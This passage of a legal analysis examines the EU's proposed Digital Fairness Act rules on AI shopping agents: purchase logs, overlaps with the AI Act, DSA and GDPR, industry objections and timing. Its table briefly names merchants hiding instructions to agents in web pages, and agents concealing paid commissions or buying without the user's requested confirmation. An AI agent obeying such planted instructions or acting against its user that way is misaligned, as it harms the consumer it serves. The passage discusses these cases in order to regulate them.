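- the consumer's instruction and the confirmation setting at the time, including earlier changes;
- the offers the agent considered, and whether each merchant paid the provider;
- what the agent showed the consumer before a confirmation, and the consumer's answer;
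- the version of the software that made the purchase.

In their accounts of Article 26, Legal 500 and Dolejš mention only one record, the durable confirmation of the consumer's initial choice. Neither reports a duty to log purchases. The AI Act requires automatic logs only for high-risk systems, which do not include ordinary shopping agents.

According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the draft American AI AGENT Act would require auditable real-time records, and users could not waive this duty.

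European authorities can demand a company's documents and trace its payments, which should help them find undisclosed commissions. But they cannot obtain a log that the provider never made. A provider might cite the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, to justify not keeping logs, because it forbids companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. Legislators could prevent this argument by requiring providers to keep purchase records for a fixed period, such as the time limit for consumer claims.

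The protocols that agents use to deal with shops could produce some of these records automatically. CERRE recommends building information duties, consent and redress into such protocols, so that compliance becomes "largely self-enforcing". However, a signed mandate would not show whether the agent had overlooked a better offer, and agents that use ordinary web pages might not create such a mandate.

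### What other EU laws cover

According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, EU digital law only partly covers AI agents. Three laws come closest to the subjects of Article 26.

The **AI Act** bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. An agent that persuaded a confused user to spend their savings could break this rule, but one that persuaded someone to overpay by €20 for shoes probably would not, because the harm is too small. CERRE calls the wording comparatively vague and its application to shopping agents untested. Because the ban protects people, a merchant that manipulates only an agent could escape it.

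The AI Act's transparency rules require providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. They would apply if an agent phoned a restaurant to book a table and a waiter answered. But they don't require the agent's provider to reveal who pays it. A program that only follows fixed rules is outside the Act.

**Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA)** prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. This covers marketplaces but not shops that sell only their own goods. It may not cover independent agents either, because a service counts as a platform only if it makes information from its users available to the public, and agents mostly answer users in private. CERRE identifies the same uncertainty about the DSA's rules on recommendation systems.

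Article 25 also excludes practices that the UCPD or the GDPR covers, so it applies to little of a consumer's dealings with a trader. It is more useful to business users. If a marketplace's interface manipulated a dental practice into buying extra gloves, Article 25 could apply even though consumer law would not.

**Article 22 of the GDPR** gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A purchase by a fully autonomous agent seems to qualify, since it leaves the user owing money. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice read the article broadly, holding that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

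But legislators wrote Article 22 mainly for decisions that companies make about people, such as refusing a loan, whereas the user of a shopping agent has asked it to decide. Even if the article applies, it allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person or that the person has explicitly consented to. A provider could probably rely on one of these exceptions when the user has chosen "confirm none".

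It would then have to let the user contest a decision and have a human review it, which Article 26 does not appear to require. The user could also ask how the system had used their data to reach the decision. But Article 22 has no rule on commissions or on showing the price before a purchase, and it would rarely apply if the user confirmed each purchase.

### Which law would prevail

Existing laws would take precedence over the DFA where they overlap, according to the Science Media Center's introduction to the statements by Busch and colleagues. The introduction cites the DSA and the KIDS Act, a September 2026 proposal on children's online safety, as examples. The UCPD already has a similar rule, under which more specific EU provisions on unfair practices prevail over it if they conflict.

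In *Wind Tre* (2018), the Court of Justice interpreted "conflict" narrowly, holding that two rules conflict only if they cannot apply side by side, not merely because they differ. If courts read the DFA in the same way, an agent provider would usually have to follow both the DFA and the AI Act. For example, it could tell a consumer that the assistant is an AI system, as the AI Act requires, and also that a shop is paying a commission. The AI Act leaves EU consumer protection law unaffected.

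The relationship with the DSA is more awkward. Article 25 of the DSA leaves practices covered by the UCPD to that directive, and the European Commission proposes to treat references to the UCPD in other laws as references to the DFA. On paper, each law would give precedence to the other. The sensible answer is that the DFA would apply, because Article 25 would not cover the practice and so could not take precedence. Legislators could add a sentence to confirm this.

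Even where two laws don't conflict, one act could lead to two investigations. If an agent used personal data to push a sponsored product, for example, both a data protection authority and a consumer authority might have a case. In *bpost* (2022), the Court of Justice accepted that two authorities may punish the same conduct under laws with different aims if clear rules make this foreseeable, the authorities coordinate, and the penalties together are proportionate.

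### Whether the rules duplicate existing law

The industry association CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, objected to the proposal on the day of publication. It argued that the DFA adds duties in areas that the DSA, the CRD and the GDPR already cover, before authorities have consistently enforced those laws (Peters, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*). ACT (2026), an association for app developers, had argued in July that the main problem was complexity and overlap, not a lack of adequate rules. Apple, Google and TikTok argued similarly in the 2025 consultation, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, which describes the argument as having "surface appeal".

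Christoph Busch argues the opposite, that the DFA closes gaps left by the DSA and the AI Act. His first impression, in Busch and colleagues, was that the new rules fit well into existing law. The table compares the two positions against four possible problems. Its answers are inferences from the laws and from accounts of the proposal.

| What happens | Existing law | What the DFA would add |
|---|---|---|
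| A provider hides that its assistant is an AI system | The AI Act requires disclosure | Nothing specific to agents |
| An agent buys without a confirmation its user asked for | Contract law, and possibly the GDPR | A duty to follow the setting, with fines |
| An agent conceals a commission | The UCPD bans undisclosed payment for ranking | Disclosure and a compulsory confirmation before the purchase |
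| A merchant hides instructions to an agent in its page | Unclear under the UCPD | Possibly the ban on manipulative interfaces |

Busch has the better argument on agents. No existing EU law requires a provider to ask which purchases need approval, or to stop before a sponsored purchase. CCIA cites deceptive design, addictive design and personalised advertising as examples of duplication, but not agents.

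CCIA objects that consumer, data protection and market surveillance authorities would all supervise rules on chatbots and agents, and calls the result an "enforcement maze". The concern is reasonable even if the duties themselves are new, because a provider with one faulty setup screen could receive questions from three authorities in each country. Deciding which authority takes the lead is a better remedy than dropping Article 26, which would leave the gap open and the other authorities in place.

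CCIA also warns that the ban on repeatedly asking people to reconsider a choice could cover reminders to turn on security features. A provider might likewise hesitate to remind users every few months that their agent can still buy without asking them. An exception for reminders that encourage more protective settings would solve this.

CERRE's summary of Busch's July paper acknowledges that early rules may suit the technology badly, but considers it riskier to wait until harmful practices and market structures are entrenched. It notes that the DSA and the Digital Markets Act arrived when the large platforms were already established. An early rule about commissions is easier to defend than one that prescribes particular settings, because commissions will matter whatever agents look like in 2030.

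### First reactions to Articles 26 and 27

The two articles have attracted little political attention so far. The day before publication, the consumer organisation BEUC supported the proposal as a whole in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*. It expected the proposal to bring clearer limits on unfair practices.

Retailers have mixed interests because many would be both merchants and agent providers. On 12 November, Ecommerce Europe, EuroCommerce and Independent Retail Europe called for effective enforcement and a focus on genuine gaps in the law, without unnecessary burdens on businesses that already comply. This general position is compatible with supporting Article 27 and opposing parts of Article 26.

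Members of the European Parliament focused on addictive design in their reactions. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate for the Greens, called the Commission's decision to propose only an opt-out a "historic mistake", according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). The Social Democrats want addictive features to stay off until a user explicitly agrees to them. Members who hold this view might also want "confirm every contract" as the default for shopping agents, but they have not said so in these reactions.

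According to the same article, neither Parliament nor the member states had taken a position on the new rules as of 12 November. No government appears to have commented publicly on Articles 26 and 27 since then.

### When the rules could apply

Parliament and the Council will each agree a position on the proposal, then negotiate a common text. Once both have adopted it, the regulation would enter into force and, under Article 40, apply 12 months later. The Science Media Center's introduction to Busch and colleagues gives 2030 as the latest year for the whole act to become binding, citing a published timeline.

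Judging by earlier laws, this is plausible but not certain. The DSA took 23 months from proposal to entry into force, and the AI Act took 39. At the DSA's pace, the DFA would enter into force in October 2028 and apply from October 2029. At the AI Act's pace, it would not apply until February 2031, and negotiations would continue past the European elections of June 2029, after which a new Parliament could want different changes.

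The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog calls 12 months short for a law that requires companies to redesign interfaces across the consumer internet. Providers of online agents can change a setup screen within weeks, but the manufacturer of a printer that reorders ink may find it harder, because it would have to update devices already in people's homes.

The transition also raises a problem for existing users. Article 26 would require providers to ask about confirmations on first use, but someone who installed an agent in 2027 will have used it for years by the time the rules apply. If "first use" meant only the very first use, the provider would never have to ask that person. Legislators could avoid this by requiring providers to ask existing users the first time they open the agent after the rules apply.

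CERRE cites estimates that agents could handle 10% to 20% of online purchases in 2030. Until the DFA applies, the UCPD, the CRD and national contract law will govern purchases made by agents, and providers will decide when their agents ask the user before buying.
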